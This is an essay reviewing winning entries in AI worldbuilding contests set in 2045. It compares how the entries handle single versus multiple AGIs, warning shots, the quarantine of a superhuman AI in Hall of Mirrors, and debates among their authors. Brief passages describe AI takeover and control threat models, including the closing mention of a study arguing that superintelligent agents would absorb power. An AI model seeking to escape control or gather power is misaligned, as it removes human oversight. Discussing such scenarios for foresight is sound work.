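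*Digital Nations* begins with Tonga, a country with little power in world politics. Rising seas drive most Tongans from their islands, and the United Nations recognises Tonga as a state without land. Other communities then ask for the same status. These nations can issue passports and currency, and a person can belong to several at once. Conrad Whitaker, a co-author, expects them to lie on a spectrum that begins with today's clubs and Facebook groups, so nobody could count them exactly.

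Less than a year after the institute announced the winners, Tuvalu, another Pacific island state, revealed plans to become the first digital nation. The team learned of the plans from the institute. Their entry had correctly predicted the region and the cause, but not the country. The order of events also differed, since Tuvalu began making digital copies of its land while people still lived there. This is about the clearest case of an entry anticipating a real event, but the event concerned climate change and international law, and the AI in the story played no part in it.

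### What the form didn't ask for

Some of the resemblances between these worlds came from the form, which required AGI, a bright future, a new institution and an explanation of how the world had avoided major wars and arms races. The form did not specify the number of AGIs, yet four of the five worlds have only one, or one joint project to build one. Siren has no rivals because almost nobody outside DeepMind funds AGI. AWSAI brings in everyone who might build an AGI, and Wagner's governments merge the leading projects.

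Burden argues for a single AGI because two powerful AIs that both wanted to help humanity might still differ slightly over how to do it, and people could get caught in the struggle. The 250-word limit probably also pushed entrants toward a single AGI, because a single project is the easiest way to explain the absence of an arms race in so little space. It also answers an objection raised when the contest was launched, that a second developer would build something more ambitious. But relying on a single AGI is risky, since any mistake in its goals affects everybody. Only *Digital Nations* relies on there being many minds and on most of them being kind.

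Three of the five worlds also depend on a frightening event. It is an alarming test result in Yass's world, runaway systems in the Cambridge team's, and a near-war between America and China in Wagner's. Kokotajlo expected writers to set some facts in their own favour, including warning shots. Yass does this least, because his characters build the tool that warns them instead of waiting for an accident, and readers could try to do the same. Yass regards this as essentially the same work as existing research into how AI systems reach their decisions.

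Two of the winning worlds have dissenters, which the form didn't ask for either. In *To Light*, AWSAI's success leads to a pill called Brightmoss that cures most diseases and slows ageing, and drones shaped like doves hand it out free. Some people refuse it and die, and Yass makes persuading them the main problem left in his world. In *Core Central*, some people campaign for their own local AI systems, less intelligent but independent of the central one. The team didn't settle that dispute, which Burden calls almost "a problem for further down the road".

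Other finalists had quite different politics. Wagner describes World-262 as an activist, left-wing utopia that chooses its rulers by lot and uses AI to talk to animals. A four-page comic tells part of the story.

In the table, Yass, Vassar and the Cambridge team all treat a powerful AI as something that could easily end the world, which gives little support to Wagner's view that many of his fellow contestants hadn't realised how hard alignment was. Only *Digital Nations* seems fairly relaxed about AI, and it is more concerned with other problems. In the story, progress on climate change is slow and uneven, and inequality hardly improves until the digital persons suggest new approaches, so AI appears mainly as a source of help.

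But these five entries are a bad sample for testing Wagner's claim. The judges had picked all of them from 144, and Wagner had recommended three of the others before the results, all of which won prizes. The entries by dw2 and Rapple fit his complaint better, since both trust a superhuman AI to be kind. Settling the question would require reading the entries that didn't reach the final.

### Seven authors and one world

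*Core Central* had seven authors, more than any other winning team in the podcast. Several researchers at two Cambridge centres in the same building were thinking of entering alone or in small groups, until their colleague Lara Mani, who studies how to communicate catastrophic risks, brought them together. Besides Mani and Burden, the team included Jessica Bland, Beba Cibralic, Catherine Richards, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Henry Shevlin.

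They first worked separately, each on the part that interested them, and later made the parts fit together. Burden recalls that they enjoyed talking so much that they wrote very little until the deadline was close. They had different ideas about what desirable AI would look like and what people should use it for first. They seem to have put some of these differences into the story rather than settling them all. For example, people in *Core Central* argue over whether a government can measure human fulfilment. The podcast's host guessed that such arguments had begun as tangents in the team's meetings.

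An outside critic at an AI Impacts workshop has much less power than a co-author, because the writer can ignore her. A co-author can write the competing step herself, and the others then have to make their sections fit it. But co-authors also have a stake in finishing, so nobody on a team of seven busy academics is likely to say two days before the deadline that the central idea doesn't work.

Shevlin thinks the method made the world feel more realistic, since no single story runs through it and nobody can sum it up in a sentence. Lone authors do tend to make history too neat. But a messier world isn't necessarily a more accurate one, because seven people adding their own developments make many claims, each of which could be wrong. They also all worked on the risks or future of AI in one building, so they could all have overlooked an assumption common to that field.

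The smaller teams divided the work differently. *Hall of Mirrors* was mostly Vassar's vision. Bryce Hidysmith wrote the short stories and the music, and Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics, did some editing and told Vassar what he could "get away with". Vassar had wanted to include a coup in 2032, in which leading Democrats respond to an election between Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Donald Trump by letting blatant fraud make the comedian Jon Stewart president. Franklin thought this was too political and it was cut, although Vassar still says that something like it could realistically happen. Franklin's objection was about what readers, and presumably judges, would accept, rather than about realism, such as how the plotters controlled the courts. Editing for that reason can make a story less like what its author really expects.

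In Nairobi, Whitaker and his friend Dexter Findley had built most of *Digital Nations* when they decided something was missing and invited Tracey Kamande, a chemist who runs a company that teaches science to children. She says the work made her question assumptions she would otherwise have kept. The team looked for statistics that Western readers might not think of, and Whitaker says finding these less visible trends was like pulling teeth. They finished the timeline the day before the deadline.

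### "Extremely contrived"

Of the winners, Vassar was the most critical of his own plot. He was once president of the Singularity Institute, which did early research on AI risk and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He told the podcast that it was "extremely contrived for AGI to develop even as fast as it does" in *Hall of Mirrors* and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

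This distortion differs from the one Kokotajlo predicted. Vassar didn't have to force himself to imagine a good outcome. His best guess is that humanity will survive because AGI will come much more slowly than in his story. But the rules required AGI to have existed for five years by 2045, so he had to bring its arrival forward, which in his view made disaster nearly certain. He then had to invent a quarantine strict enough to prevent it. If the rules had let AGI arrive in 2080, he could have written a hopeful world that he also thought likely.

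The quarantine is only a temporary answer, as he says himself. Someone will eventually need a more permanent one, and both of the entry's short stories hint at the danger. In one, a character produces a piece of Siren's superhuman music, and in the other a character listens to it. The companies have allowed this because they assume music is normally harmless. The timeline stops in 2045, so readers never learn whether the companies were right.

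Even leaving Siren aside, Vassar puts the chance that his society would fall apart before 2045 at more than 70 per cent, and perhaps more than 80. He says he tried not to rely on any lucky event with less than about a 10 per cent chance, which is a loose standard if a story needs several such events. Still, few other entrants estimated how much luck their stories needed.

Yass had doubts about particular steps in his timeline. In it, an international convention agrees, after a week of relaxed discussion, on how an aligned AI should combine the wishes of people who want incompatible things. Yass thinks this is a central question for any aligned AI and says the theory needs far more work. He has since explained that he didn't expect such a quick compromise, but predicted one because he was afraid that predicting endless quarrelling would help to cause it.

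That resembles Wagner's decision to make his political reforms look effortless. It is reasonable for a campaigner, but someone using the entry as a plan would badly underestimate the time needed.

Burden was uneasy about the way countries join Core Central. A leader who refuses leaves her people with a lower standard of living than their neighbours, so joining is voluntary only in a weak sense. He said he was "still not sure how I feel about this part". He thought it likely enough that countries would join under this pressure, but he was unsure whether that belonged in a future people should want.

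Several entrants valued the exercise even where they doubted the result. Before the contest, Yass saw no answer to the geopolitics of AI and could only hope that companies would behave well. The contest made him think of one possible solution, though he doesn't claim it will work. Vassar said that writing had made some of his thinking more concrete, but that his basic sense of where the world was going had been fairly stable for years.

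### Prediction markets again

Foresight Institute ran its own worldbuilding challenge, also set in 2045. In its podcast about the results, the institute says detailed scenarios should lead people to ask what they can do now to bring about the futures they want.

Foresight's winner, *Cities of Orare*, describes a world run with AI-powered prediction markets. In *Rising Choir*, which came second, AI and robots are present throughout daily life, and a system called V.O.I.C.E. transforms communication and democratic participation. Both entries use AI to help people make decisions together, as Wagner did in World-88. Wagner wanted better government mainly so that humanity could recognise and survive misaligned AI, whereas *Cities of Orare* presents it as a benefit in itself.

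Prediction markets suit this kind of contest. They count as a new institution, and people can already try one on a small scale, so a writer can easily explain how the story's world developed from the present. A writer can also use them to show a government improving without saying which policies it should adopt, which avoids annoying readers who disagree about policy.

### After the prizes

The Future of Life Institute's main follow-up was the podcast *Imagine A World*. Its host, Guillaume Riesen, asked the authors about daily life in their worlds, the dangers on the way and what they hoped readers would take from them. The institute said it endorsed none of the ideas, and asked listeners to consider whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer. It also offered to help storytellers working on films about the future and to put people in touch with the teams.

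This served the institute's first goal, getting people to think more hopefully about the future, better than its second, finding ideas for policy. The Future of Life Institute says on its contest page that it hopes the worlds will "inspire real-world initiatives", but the follow-up it describes is the podcast and other media work. No policy project has been publicly traced to a contest entry. The 2019 summit had a better record, leading to two papers on AI assistants.

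If a government adopted an idea from the entries, it would be hard to credit the contest. An idea can influence policy without anyone recording where it came from, and some of the entries' best ideas weren't new in 2022. Researchers were already trying to understand how AI systems work internally, and economists had been writing about prediction markets for decades.

The institute's thinking has also moved away from some of these worlds. Yass solved the problem of who should control a superintelligent AI by supposing that one with people's interests at heart would hand control back to them. The contest page now links to Aguirre's study *Control Inversion*. According to its subtitle, superintelligent AI agents "would absorb power, not grant it".
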